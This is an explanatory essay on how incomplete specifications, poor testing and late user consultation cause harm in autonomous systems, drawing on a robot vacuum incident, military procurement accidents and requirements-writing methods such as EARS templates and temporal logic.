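# Specification failures in buying and deploying autonomous systems

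## The parties, the specification and the four kinds of failure

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse robots, robot vacuum cleaners, some weapons and AI agents that operate software. Engineers build such a system to a specification, which states what it must do, under which conditions and how well, and they later judge the finished system against it. The system can cause harm even though no part of it has broken if the specification is wrong or incomplete, if someone turns it badly into code, or if nobody tests the result properly or explains its limits. Engineers then ask where the work went wrong, and lawyers and customers ask who should have noticed.

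A small accident in South Korea illustrates most of the elements of a specification failure. In early February 2015, a 52-year-old woman in the city of Changwon turned on her robot vacuum cleaner and lay down on the floor for a nap. The machine sucked in the ends of her hair. According to CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015), she looked for the power switch while the motor kept running, could not free herself, and called the emergency services. Four firefighters came to detach the machine. She lost some hair but was otherwise mostly unhurt.

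The press reports do not establish who made the machine. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, initially identified it as a Roomba, but iRobot, which makes Roombas, replied that it was not one of theirs. We can therefore only infer from the machine's behavior what its specification left out. The Irish Times' *South Korean woman’s hair ‘eaten’ by robot vacuum cleaner* reports that such machines use sensors to avoid obstacles, stay off stairs, and find dust and debris, and hair on a floor looks much more like debris than like an obstacle.

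The most likely omission is a condition of use. CBS News points out that many middle-aged and elderly people in South Korea prefer to rest on the floor, and that Western mattresses became widely available there only in the 1990s. In *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, two roboticists and a law professor, Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), suspect that the designers never thought about someone sleeping on a floor mat, while the woman may have assumed that the robot would avoid her. A prohibition also seems to be missing. "Clean the floor" does not imply "do not pull on anything attached to a person", so somebody has to write the second requirement separately. Crowe reports that the machine ran for more than a minute after catching the hair. A requirement that a person lying beside the machine can switch it off, or that the brush stops when it meets steady resistance, would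 probably have shortened this to a few unpleasant seconds.

Other vacuum cleaners have failed in similar ways. In a 2019 public notice, *電気ストーブ × ロボット掃除機の火災にご注意！*, the Tokyo Fire Department reported two fires that began when robot vacuums pushed electric heaters against something flammable. The department noted that these machines have sensors that turn them back at walls and keep them from falling down stairs, but that they can still start a fire under some conditions of use. It advised users to read the conditions in the manual and to unplug any heater before leaving the robot to run by itself.

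In the usual engineering vocabulary, the Changwon vacuum may not have failed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard for software terms, which defines a failure as the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. The vacuum performed its function of picking things up off the floor, and if no specified limit concerned people, it also stayed within its limits.

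*What was Said, What was not Said* (Jahanian, 2025) describes the same gap in a much more disciplined setting, the automatic safety systems of industrial plants. Specifications there typically state what must happen (close the valve when the tank passes 98 bar) and rarely what must not (send no reset command while the pump is in emergency shutdown). One reason, in Jahanian's experience, is that people assume the supplier already knows about such faults and will deal with them. A requirement that nobody writes down is then left out of the design, and also out of the tests, because they check the design against the specification. This is one engineer's experience, not a survey, but the mechanism does not depend on the industry.

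ISO's standard for car makers, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by shortcomings in a vehicle's functions, and leaves electronic faults to a separate series of standards. It lists "insufficiencies of specification" among the causes and also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. An equivalent standard for household products would surely count napping beside a robot vacuum cleaner as foreseeable misuse.

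### Procurers, developers and end-users

Many people in Changwon knew that Koreans sleep on the floor, and somebody at a components firm presumably knew how a dust sensor responds to hair. One person had to know both facts to see the hazard, because neither is alarming by itself.

Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, sort the people involved by their goals and skills. End-users operate or rely on the finished system. They are experts in their own task and may need training, but nobody expects them to understand the technology deeply. Developers build the underlying sensors, algorithms or models. They want to make those components better and more widely applicable, and are largely indifferent to how people use them. "Procurers or merchants" work out what end-users need, turn that into a design specification and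 assemble a system from the available technology. They understand both the end-users' task and the technology well enough to do this, but are not necessarily expert in either.

"Procurer" is therefore a wider term than "buyer". A company that buys sensors, motors and navigation software, assembles them into a vacuum cleaner and sells it to households is a procurer, even though its customers would call it the manufacturer. An army that defines a task for a drone and orders a system to perform it is also a procurer. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault*, a plain-language account of the theory, describes procurers only as the people who ask developers for a specific technology, which leaves out assembling and selling.

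The roles can also overlap, as Grimm and colleagues acknowledge. A robotaxi operator that writes its own driving software and runs its own fleet is both developer and procurer, and its passengers are the end-users. The exchange that would otherwise take place between two companies must still take place between two departments, where an outsider may find it harder to discover whether it did.

End-users should tell the procurer what they need, and the procurer should pass this on to the developer. The developer should report the system's limits back by the same route. Suppose a procurer asks for a system that finds people in red shirts. Smart and colleagues say the developer should answer that no such detector exists, because the available software finds red, person-shaped blobs, and a blue light or a nearby apple will make it fail. The procurer can then change the requirement, pay for a better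 sensor, or tell the end-user where the system will not work. In this scheme end-users and developers never deal with each other directly, so if the procurer does not ask how people use their floors, the developer is unlikely to find out.

### The four kinds of failure

Smart, Grimm and Hartzog divide failures into four kinds and illustrate all of them with one crash. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. They write that the sensor system misidentified a truck as a cloud.

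A sensing failure occurs when the system does not correctly identify an object or property named in the requirement. The authors call this a "syntactic failure" and give the example of a truck mistaken for a cloud. It usually happens because what an artificial sensor measures differs from what humans perceive without effort.

In a translation failure, which Grimm and colleagues call a "semantic failure", someone turns a human goal into rules, objectives or code wrongly or incompletely. "Detect everything the car might run into" is easy to say but hard to convert into something a computer can execute. Their category covers both wrong logic and cases where the procurer leaves a needed relationship out of the specification.

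A testing failure occurs when the test set lacks a test the system needed, or when someone carries out that test badly. For the crash, the missing test would be one with white objects lit from behind. The paper holds the developer largely responsible for this kind of failure, but the procurer shares responsibility if the developer never received a full account of the intended uses.

A warning failure occurs when a limit of the system is known or discoverable, but nobody makes it clear to the party who needs to know. The warning to Brown would have been that the sensors are not good enough when the sun is in certain positions. Developers can fail to warn procurers, and procurers can fail to warn end-users.

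One accident can involve several of these failures, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. The 2021 article defines syntactic failure in two ways, first as the developer's failure to tell the procurer how the sensors might go wrong, and later as the machine's failure to identify something. Only the first is in itself anyone's fault. It seems better to use the term only for the machine's failure and to treat the developer's silence as a warning failure, since a sensor can misread an object even after the developer has explained its limits.

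The classification of the vacuum cleaner's failure depends on its specification, which nobody outside the company has quoted. If the specification required the machine to avoid people and the sensors registered hair as dust, that was a sensing failure. If the requirements didn't cover people lying down, it was a translation failure on Grimm and colleagues' broad definition. Either way, there was very probably a testing failure, because a trial with a long-haired wig on the floor is cheap and would have exposed the problem.

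### Why the behaviour is hard to predict

Smart and colleagues note that a robot's software is deterministic, meaning that exactly the same inputs produce the same outputs. They explain that this helps very little because several programs usually run in parallel, and their inputs come from sensors in a world that never repeats itself exactly.

A camera converts light into electrical charge and then into numbers, without identifying objects. Red light gives the same kind of numbers whether it comes off a shirt or an apple. The software has to classify a cluster of 216 pixels, with red, green and blue values in certain ranges, as a shirt, an apple or something new. A person does this with background knowledge, for instance that shirts are made of cloth and tend to be wrapped around people, while apples are small and grow on trees. Nobody can write all of that knowledge down for a machine. Labelling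 an apple as a person in a red shirt seems absurd to an onlooker, but the system has only pixel values to work with, and these may be nearly the same for both.

The other difficulty concerns the cases between the tests. A household thermostat is easy to predict. Turn it up a little and the heating gives a small surge; turn it up a lot and the surge is bigger. Engineers can model the arrangement with three parameters, and control theory, the mathematics of such feedback systems, guarantees that small changes in a reading produce predictable changes in behaviour over a stated range. If the response *f* only ever rises with the input, then for any setting *b* between *a* and *c*,

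*f*(*a*) ≤ *f*(*b*) ≤ *f*(*c*),

so two tests at the ends put bounds on everything in the middle. Standards for physical products rely on this. Replace the thermostat's simple model with a deep neural network, which has millions of parameters that a training procedure adjusts to fit examples, and the guarantee goes. Grimm and colleagues put it in the same terms: the response to *b* need not lie between the responses to *a* and *c*.

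*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a study of how cars perceive road signs, reports one consequence. During an approach to a stop sign on a rainy night, the average confidence of a group of models that the sign was there rose and then fell. An engineer who had checked only the start of the approach and the moment of highest confidence would not have expected the fall.

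Smart and colleagues go further and write that, if the thermostat used a neural network, nobody could predict the effect of a small change without having seen that exact change before. That looks too strong as a general claim.

 Learned models respond smoothly to many small changes, and the trouble is that only testing reveals which ones.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tests were run in simulation, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths each. The models completed 79 to 97% of their tasks when undisturbed, and 40 to 63% when averaged over all the disturbances. A buyer could not have predicted from the undisturbed scores which models would fail under a particular disturbance. As motion blur increased, one model's success rate fell to 60.5%, then 28.6%, then 2.2% of its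 normal level, while another's stayed near 68% throughout. When the instruction came with distracting extra content, two models fell to under 2% of their normal rate at the mildest strength, and the other five kept between 60 and 73%.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with six released systems. Their scores on standard tasks ranged from 96.5 to 98.1%, too close together to rank with any confidence. The average was still about 95% when the experimenters changed the lighting, but it dropped to 58% when they moved the camera. The system with the lowest standard score held up best across the disturbances. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), an earlier study with the same set of disturbances, recorded falls from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera view or the robot's starting position. All three studies used simulated tasks, so the percentages do not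 carry over to a factory or a living room, but they do show that a high score under one set of conditions does not guarantee a high score under another.

### What developers and procurers can control

Smart, Grimm and Hartzog's "education theory of fault" addresses how anyone can be at fault for what an autonomous system does when nobody can fully predict it. They first took up the question in 2017 at We Robot, a conference on robotics and law, and published the full version in 2021. They concede that developers and procurers cannot control an autonomous system the way a car maker controls an airbag, and they compare the work to coaching. But developers and procurers have a great deal of control over how thoroughly they test the system and how clearly they explain its limits to each other and to end-users. The theory locates fault in how they do this testing and explaining, and offers that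 as one possible basis for legal liability alongside others.

The authors' argument depends on distinguishing limits that people know about or could discover from limits that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In their view, only unforeseeable limits excuse the parties. Floor-sleeping in South Korea was discoverable, at least for a company that sells vacuum cleaners there. Many cases will be harder to judge. No test set can cover every condition, and developers usually choose tests by weighing the cost of each against the likelihood and risk of the condition it covers. A party can therefore always reply that the fatal case looked too improbable to be worth the money. The authors call their theory a provocation and admit that it does not yet settle which tests matter most, or how anyone can know that recorded test data resemble the place where the robot will work.

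## Involving users and developers before the requirements are fixed

A vacuum-cleaner company can learn that its customers sleep on the floor by asking them before it writes the specification, or by running a trial after it has built the machine. Asking first is cheaper and leaves the company free to change the design. Some of the most detailed evidence on what happens when users are consulted late concerns armed forces, which hire outside companies to build complicated software and investigate their worst accidents at length.

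### The phases of a large purchase

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) divide a typical military purchase into six phases. The procurer assesses what its forces need to be able to do, turns those needs into technical requirements, looks for suppliers and invites tenders, evaluates the bids and selects one, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the result.

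End-users have an obvious role in assessing needs, trying out the product during delivery, and the later review. Procurers can easily leave them out when setting technical requirements, which looks like a job for engineers. Developers often join only at the invitation to tender, when the procurer may already have written a requirement that no existing sensor can meet. Goussac and Boulanin warn that anything the procurer leaves out of the requirements may be difficult to add afterwards.

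Engineers call a strict sequence of requirements, design, development, testing and deployment a "waterfall". Each stage depends on the one before it being finished. The alternative is iterative development, in which a team builds a limited version, lets users try it, revises the requirements and repeats the process. The software engineer Barry Boehm published an iterative method, the "spiral model", in 1988 because the sequential method was working badly for complex software.

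The waterfall approach makes more sense for aircraft and vehicles than for software, because they fail in more predictable ways, and its formal stages give officials a chance to stop a bad purchase. But it can also leave an early mistake uncorrected for years. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, 79 major American weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. Operators who first try a system near the end of that period are commenting on decisions made a decade earlier.

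### How late consultation prepares an accident

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that many military software accidents begin in the early years, when an armed force and its contractor settle the design with little input from the people who will operate it. Ding cites an estimate that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in military aviation are made at the concept stage. The estimate seems to come from a 1984 study, so the exact range deserves little weight, but the general point is plausible.

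On this account, late consultation does damage in three ways. The first is that it produces poor interfaces. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked for decades on the US Army's Patriot air defence system, told Ding about an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel, so soldiers had to use it.

Late consultation also leaves weaknesses undiscovered, because developers do not know how operators will use the system. For instance, before a Patriot battery failed at Dhahran in 1991, specialists had discounted the possibility that crews would run its computer for long periods without a restart.

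Finally, involving operators late leaves known faults in place. They report a problem during the last tests, and by then a redesign costs too much or takes too long. The procurer knowingly accepts the fault and owes the operators at least a warning.

Ding tests the theory by process tracing, which compares what each competing explanation predicts about the course of an accident with the record. If late consultation was to blame, developers and procurement officials should have made the decisive choices years earlier. The strongest evidence would be a known weakness that did not make the system more complex and that more training could not have fixed. Ding deliberately chose accidents that other scholars use to illustrate rival theories, and drew on declassified documents, old online discussions among engineers, and interviews. Official inquiries were not enough because the military operators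 who usually staff them tend to avoid examining the design process, which could implicate senior procurement officials.

### Four American cases

On 3 July 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks and classifies aircraft, had correct data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might.

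The Aegis display had no indicator of whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. Controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the difference in their heads or on paper during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the developer, RCA, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier systems of this type, and he argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. His managers reasonably objected that the display was short of space, that operators already had a lot to read, and that the width of the radar beam could make the calculation unreliable. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for one. But according to Jaffe, the Navy's comments came from senior officers on the project team who had not operated these systems, and its review of the requirements document amounted to one meeting of a few hours. The supervisor may well have been right that the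 Navy never asked for the indicator, but this was weak evidence that its operators didn't need one.

The trials were also unlikely to reveal the problem. Government auditors found that simulated threats came from a predictable area, and that crews could guess when a test was about to start because other aircraft left the range. The auditors published this three weeks after the shootdown but had finished their interviews before it, so hindsight probably had little effect on their findings. The Defense Department's 153-page investigation report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

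It is less clear that the missing indicator caused the mistake. A later reconstruction by Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer, suggests that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's label and gave the old one to a US Navy plane that was landing far away. If the crew then asked about the old label, an indicator would have correctly shown a descent, but for the Navy plane. Ding fairly replies that the system should have alerted operators to the change, but that is a different missing requirement from the one Jaffe wanted. Someone may instead have read a falling distance as a falling altitude, in which case the indicator would probably have helped.

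The Patriot case fits the theory better. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three of the system's 12 engagements were friendly-fire incidents. A Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and disabled it without hurting anyone. About a week later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

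Much of the trouble came from the equipment meant to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. It had performed poorly in training exercises, and a Pentagon advisory panel wrote in 2005 that it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. Hawley's explanation is that Raytheon, the developer, built the upgrades to meet technical targets and left operators to handle whatever the software got wrong. Nobody checked until the end of development whether operators could do this. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had about a minute to do so. Testers had identified the risk that a Patriot would mistake an aircraft for a missile homing in on its radar, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in the operators' training.

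In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier its commander had put the navigation system into backup mode, which allowed crew at different stations to take over the steering. The crew, who had only touch screens to work with, lost track of which station controlled which propeller. US accident investigators concluded that the design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the system. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy could have asked them at little cost before it announced the contract in 2008.

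The Navy then decided to bring back physical throttles. Ding finds no evidence that the redesign will involve end-users, which seems slightly harsh given that crews had asked for the throttles.

During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, which develops programs in short cycles with constant user feedback. The operation moved more than 120,000 people, and the tool began to fail intermittently as the number of flights exceeded its capacity. Within 12 hours the team had added computing capacity and made the display more compact, while liaison officers told the team what the planners needed. By contrast, a Lockheed Martin project that Kessel Run had replaced still had little contact with its users a decade after the requirements were set.

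This is weaker evidence than the three accidents. It covers one 17-day operation, and a scheduling error would most likely have sent a plane to the wrong airfield rather than killed anyone. It also concerns repairs to software already in service, so it shows that close contact with users makes a fault quicker to fix, but not that early contact prevents the fault.

### Complexity, crews or procurement

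Two older theories explain the same accidents differently. The sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents" theory holds that serious failures are unavoidable in systems that are very complex and so tightly coupled that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, applies the theory to autonomous weapons. Components can interact in ways that operators cannot see and do not know to look for. Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles happened despite careful design, training and backup systems.

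If this is right, consulting users helps only with problems that somebody can imagine. In the F/A-18 incident, Patriot radars working close together produced false missile tracks, and probably no operator would have mentioned that possibility in a requirements meeting in the 1980s. Users can also make matters worse by asking for more, which adds complexity. RCA worried that such complexity would overload the Aegis display.

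The other theory, that of "high-reliability organisations", suggests that a good crew can manage a mediocre interface. Some military organisations, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines, have run dangerous technology with excellent safety records, which scholars credit to experienced crews, respect for expertise and a habit of learning from small failures. The McCain's bridge team was acutely fatigued and poorly trained on its equipment, and the Vincennes had operators with little experience of Aegis under stress. Other crews presumably used similar displays for years without a disaster.

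Ding accepts parts of both accounts but argues that the problems they describe often begin in procurement. A poor development process can produce needless complexity and leave a crew with a system that even experts would struggle to use. More experience would have done little to help a Patriot crew that had bad information and a minute to decide. On the McCain, the commander used backup mode partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. Under high-reliability theory, such a departure from procedure would normally count as useful initiative, but here it removed safeguards.

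The four cases establish that the mechanism is real, since in the Patriot and McCain cases people knew about the faults, or could have learned of them by asking, well before anyone died. I would not use the cases to measure how much early consultation reduces accidents. Nearly all American military software of the period came out of a waterfall process, so almost any accident would trace back to one, and the study has no sample of waterfall systems that worked safely or of iterative ones that failed. Some of the best testimony comes from engineers who had argued for a different design and have a motive to remember being right. All four cases are American, which Ding attributes to access to records and interviewees. None involves the kind of machine learning that makes newer systems hard to predict, and two of the systems, the McCain's navigation console and the Kabul scheduler, were not autonomous.

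### The pressure for speed

Consulting users and developers takes time, and armed forces want new systems quickly. Goussac and Boulanin report that representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take weeks or months to develop. In Ukraine, an advantage from new software can disappear within months as the enemy adapts. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomes the shift to faster buying and argues in *The Pentagon Chooses Learning over Losing* that adaptability matters more than performance. Delay also harms soldiers if they go without a useful system while a committee refines its requirements.

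Ukraine has done more than anyone to shorten the route between users and developers. Brave1, a state initiative that began in April 2023, runs an online marketplace with over 1,000 products. Military units can buy from it directly, so the end-users and the procurers are almost the same people. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public.

Britain's 2024 procurement model allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. Its default is spiral development, in which forces receive a basic version quickly and improve it with experience. The American Replicator initiative, launched in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using a purchasing route that avoids the usual federal regulations. Goussac and Boulanin write that it remains unclear how the Pentagon applies its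 own rules on responsible AI on this timetable.

These reforms need not conflict with Ding's advice, since iterative buying can bring users in more often than the waterfall process did. But when a first version goes straight to a unit in combat, some of the feedback may come from accidents. That seems tolerable for a small surveillance drone but much less so for a system that can shoot down an airliner. Ding makes a similar exception for nuclear command and control. The SIPRI paper also raises the risk that close collaboration lets suppliers shape the requirements around what they already sell.

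Recent American changes to weapons buying have done more to reduce late scrutiny than to guarantee early consultation. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announcing an overhaul in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The accompanying memorandum called for less oversight of testing. A month later GAO reported that test policies for the two purchasing routes with the most spending largely did not require continuing user feedback. In nearly half of the eight programmes it examined in detail, officials had not asked testers for advice when planning the purchase. GAO had drafted its findings before the overhaul and did not assess it.

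One of GAO's remedies is a written user agreement, which commits a programme to involving users throughout development and records who decides on required capabilities and acceptance. The Pentagon already requires one for programmes on its software acquisition pathway. GAO wanted more programmes to include such agreements in their test plans, and the Navy was the only service to reject the idea, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). GAO also recommended giving testers a say in early planning, and its records still listed that recommendation as open in March 2026.

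The Pentagon has shrunk the independent office that oversees operational testing, the realistic trials that come before full production. Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some left the list for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or completed testing. Military Times reports that by February 2026 the office covered only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one fast-track route. Staff told GAO that the services might use that route to avoid certain tests. GAO describes this as a risk and has not identified a faulty weapon that reached troops as a result.

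Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has since stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports. Myers (2026) reports in *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition* that a new Army command plans to streamline the purchase of autonomous systems. Final testing is a poor time to hear from users for the first time, but a procurer that shortens testing without consulting users earlier may not hear from them until the system is in service.

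### What to settle before writing the specification

A procurer should first be able to say why it needs an autonomous system, whether something simpler would work, and whether it can realistically use the system legally and with its existing staff. Goussac and Boulanin derive these questions from governments' commitments on military AI, but they could also be useful to a hospital or a warehouse. They add that the procurer needs its own way to check suppliers' claims, either in-house or through an independent evaluator.

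The procurer should then decide whom to consult according to their jobs. For a ship's combat system, that means people who sit at the console during a watch, not only the officers who manage the programme. They should describe bad days as well as normal ones, including how long the equipment runs without a restart, what they do when two alarms sound together, and which readings they have to work out by hand. Developers should hear this directly where possible, so that they can say at once which requests their sensors or software cannot meet. This departs from the scheme of Grimm and colleagues, in which everything passes through the procurer, but Jaffe's experience suggests that much can get lost on the way.

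The procurer also needs to know when design changes will become expensive. User trials should take place before then, and the budget should cover fixing the problems they reveal. Somebody must have the authority to change the specification when users object. Otherwise, the procurer can hold many consultations and still end up with the Patriot's problem.

When a procurer has skipped this stage, the paperwork often shows only a single short review of the requirements, comments only from managers, or a plan that does not mention operators until the final trial. If a developer rejects a safety feature because the customer never requested it, the procurer has good reason to consult the operators.

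Other signs appear once the system is in use. After the McCain collision, operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screens to prevent accidental rudder changes, and ignored fault messages because the display was hard to interpret. A fellow officer recalled that the man directing the Vincennes's weapons used his screen as a place to stick notes. One person's workaround may reflect only on that person, but if several crews have adopted the same one, the procurer should examine the specification before blaming them.

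## Writing down what the system must recognise and do

After consultation, a procurer has a collection of wishes in ordinary language, such as "keep an eye on the warehouse and tell us about intruders". A developer cannot build from that sentence, and nobody could use it to decide whether the finished robot works. Grimm and colleagues propose a way of writing requirements that is stricter than everyday speech but looser than a mathematical language. They admit that most of it is good practice from software engineering, but they add a rule that every human term must be paired with a statement of which sensor, measurement or piece of software will stand for it.

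### The method step by step

The procurer starts by writing a vocabulary. Nouns are the things the system must recognise or handle, verbs are the actions it must recognise or carry out, and modifiers are the attributes that matter, such as whether a person is standing or lying down. For the robot vacuum cleaner in Changwon, someone would have had to decide at this point whether to include "person" and "lying down".

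Next, the procurer combines the words into relationships. Some describe what the system must notice, such as a person in the building, and others describe how it must respond, such as by confronting that person. The procurer then adds assumptions that set limits on each term. "Hot" might mean 35°C or more, and "box" might mean a cardboard container between two stated sizes. The procurer also estimates how likely each event is. Finally, the procurer writes scenarios that describe the surroundings, a sequence of events and the expected behaviour throughout.

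For each term in the vocabulary that the system must recognise, the developer should state which sensors will detect it and how. For each action, the developer should explain which motors and sensors will carry it out. The two parties can then write tests at each level. Small tests check single terms, such as whether the robot detects a person who is sitting down. Larger tests check that actions follow in the right order and don't happen at the wrong time, and the scenarios test everything together. If a scenario fails although all the small tests pass, the fault is probably in the logic or the assumptions.

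### A robot that patrols a warehouse

The worked example is a security robot that patrols a building and raises an alarm if it finds anyone except the guard, who carries a pass. These are its main terms:

| Term | What stands for it |
|---|---|
| Person | A person-shaped blob in the view of an infrared camera |
| Equipment | An obstacle that a knee-height laser scan detects and that is not a wall |
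| Space | The building's blueprint, with doors and windows marked |
| Security pass | A radio tag, readable within ten feet |
| Detect | The laser or camera registers a new object, and still does so from other locations |
| Patrol | Visit all physically accessible places, at *n* square metres an hour, with little backtracking |
| Confront | Move within three feet of the person and ask for a pass |
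| Verify pass | The scanner reads a known tag |
| Raise alarm | Send a wireless signal |

Writing the right-hand column starts a negotiation. The procurer lists the equipment to expect, such as boxes, benches and forklifts. The developer replies that the laser works poorly with tall, skinny objects and in bright daylight. The procurer can then put such objects in containers, hang drapes on the tables and keep the robot out of full sunlight, or the developer can change the robot, for example by adding a vertical laser. If neither makes a change, both still know about these limits before they sign.

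The relationships have a gap that is easy to miss. The robot always patrols. When it detects a person, it confronts them and checks their pass, and if the check fails it raises the alarm. If it meets the guard, it finds the pass valid and resumes its patrol, then detects the guard again and confronts them again. It repeats this for as long as the guard is in view, even though all the sensors work and the software does exactly what the procurer wrote.

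Grimm and colleagues solve this by adding another verb, "track", so that the robot can treat a person it has already checked as the same person. The developer must then implement it, which raises new questions, such as how long the robot should remember somebody who has walked behind a shelf. This is a translation failure, and the procurer finds it on paper, before anyone buys hardware.

The paper also notes a problem with two people but does not explain it. The distances in the table suggest that an intruder standing near the guard could pass the check on the guard's tag, since the robot approaches to within three feet but its scanner reads tags up to ten feet away. The alarm rule also appears to have a gap, because the robot raises the alarm only after a confrontation and a failed check, so a thief who runs away in time may never trigger it. Reading the rules one at a time is unlikely to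 reveal this gap, but working through a scenario in which an intruder enters, tries to steal something and leaves would reveal it.

Assumptions need the same attention. An intruder might crouch, so the person detector needs more tests. The procurer may assume that the guard comes round once an hour and always turns on the lights, so somebody must decide what the robot should do if the guard comes twice or leaves them off. The procurer may also assume that the robot can see every part of the building. A forklift parked across an aisle would make that false, but the patrol would still count as complete under the definition in the table, because the aisle is no longer accessible. The paper proposes that the robot raise an alarm when too much of the space is out of its view.

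### Making "patrol" measurable

The patrol scenario first sets limits on the building's size, the number of corners in its walls, how much equipment it holds, how far apart the equipment stands and how often people move it. Within those limits, the robot has to visit every part of the space in a stated time, detect new equipment with a stated probability, and raise no more than one false alarm in a stated number of patrols. The intruder scenario adds limits on where the person enters and leaves, how fast they move and where the item lies. The suggested standard for success is an 80% detection rate, perhaps adjusted for the size of the warehouse.

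The buyer needs a limit on false alarms as well as a detection rate, because a robot that sounded the alarm on every patrol would detect every intruder. Anyone who specifies an 80% detection rate also accepts that one intruder in five will go undetected, and should tell the warehouse's owner.

These numbers also constrain each other. Suppose an intruder spends 20 minutes in a spot that the robot can see only as it passes, and the robot passes each spot once every *T* minutes. If *T* is at least 20, the chance that it comes by in time is

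20 / *T*,

so 80% detection requires a full round every 25 minutes. In a warehouse of 5,000 square metres, the robot would have to cover 12,000 square metres an hour, even with a perfect camera. A specification that asked for 2,000 square metres an hour in one place and 80% detection in another would be impossible to meet under these assumptions, since the chance would be about 13%. A camera that can see down a whole aisle makes the task easier, but the procurer still cannot choose the two figures separately.

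Grimm and colleagues expect developers to run many of these scenarios in simulation, using the error rates measured for each sensor in the small tests. The number of runs needed to establish an 80% rate is a question for acceptance testing.

### Prose, templates and formal logic

Most buyers write requirements in ordinary prose. Everyone involved can read it, so a guard can object that the robot is going to do the wrong thing. But *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, by Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues at Rolls-Royce, points out that unrestricted language is imprecise, and that problems in the customer's requirements carry over into every more detailed document that follows. Human readers often fill the gaps without noticing. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites the British Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to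 move back soon but "do not cut in". Driving instructors spend much of their time explaining what such rules mean in particular cases, and somebody has to write the equivalent for a self-driving car.

A sentence template restricts the form of requirements written in English. A typical one, from Glinz's university course *Requirements Engineering I* (2019), has a condition, a subject, an action, its objects and a restriction. In his example, when a turnstile's sensor registers a valid card, the system has to send the unlocking command within 100 milliseconds. The EARS templates have separate patterns for normal events ("when") and unwanted ones ("if ... then"). The second seems especially useful because it prompts the writer to think about what could go wrong. For example, if the brush meets steady resistance, then the vacuum cleaner shall stop it within half a second.

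Formal logic replaces the English with symbols that have exactly one meaning. Temporal logic, the usual choice for robots, adds □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "if". Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, use it to tell a robot to visit the regions near five windows:

◇B ∧ ◇C ∧ ◇D ∧ ◇E ∧ ◇F.

A robot can satisfy this formula by visiting each window once, in any order, even if that takes a year. A patrol needs at least □◇B, which means that at every moment another visit to B is still to come. A useful patrol also needs a deadline, and although the notation does not supply one, it makes the omission easy to see.

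One of the warehouse requirements can be written in all three ways:

- In prose, "the robot should promptly report anyone without a pass".
- In a template, "when the pass check fails, the robot shall send the alarm signal within 5 seconds".
- In temporal logic, □(check_failed → ◇<sub>[0,5]</sub> alarm_sent).

The template already specifies what "promptly" means and what triggers the alarm. The advantage of the formula is that software can analyse it. A program can look for contradictions between hundreds of such formulas. It can also search every possible run of a simplified model of the robot for one that breaks the rule, which engineers call model checking.

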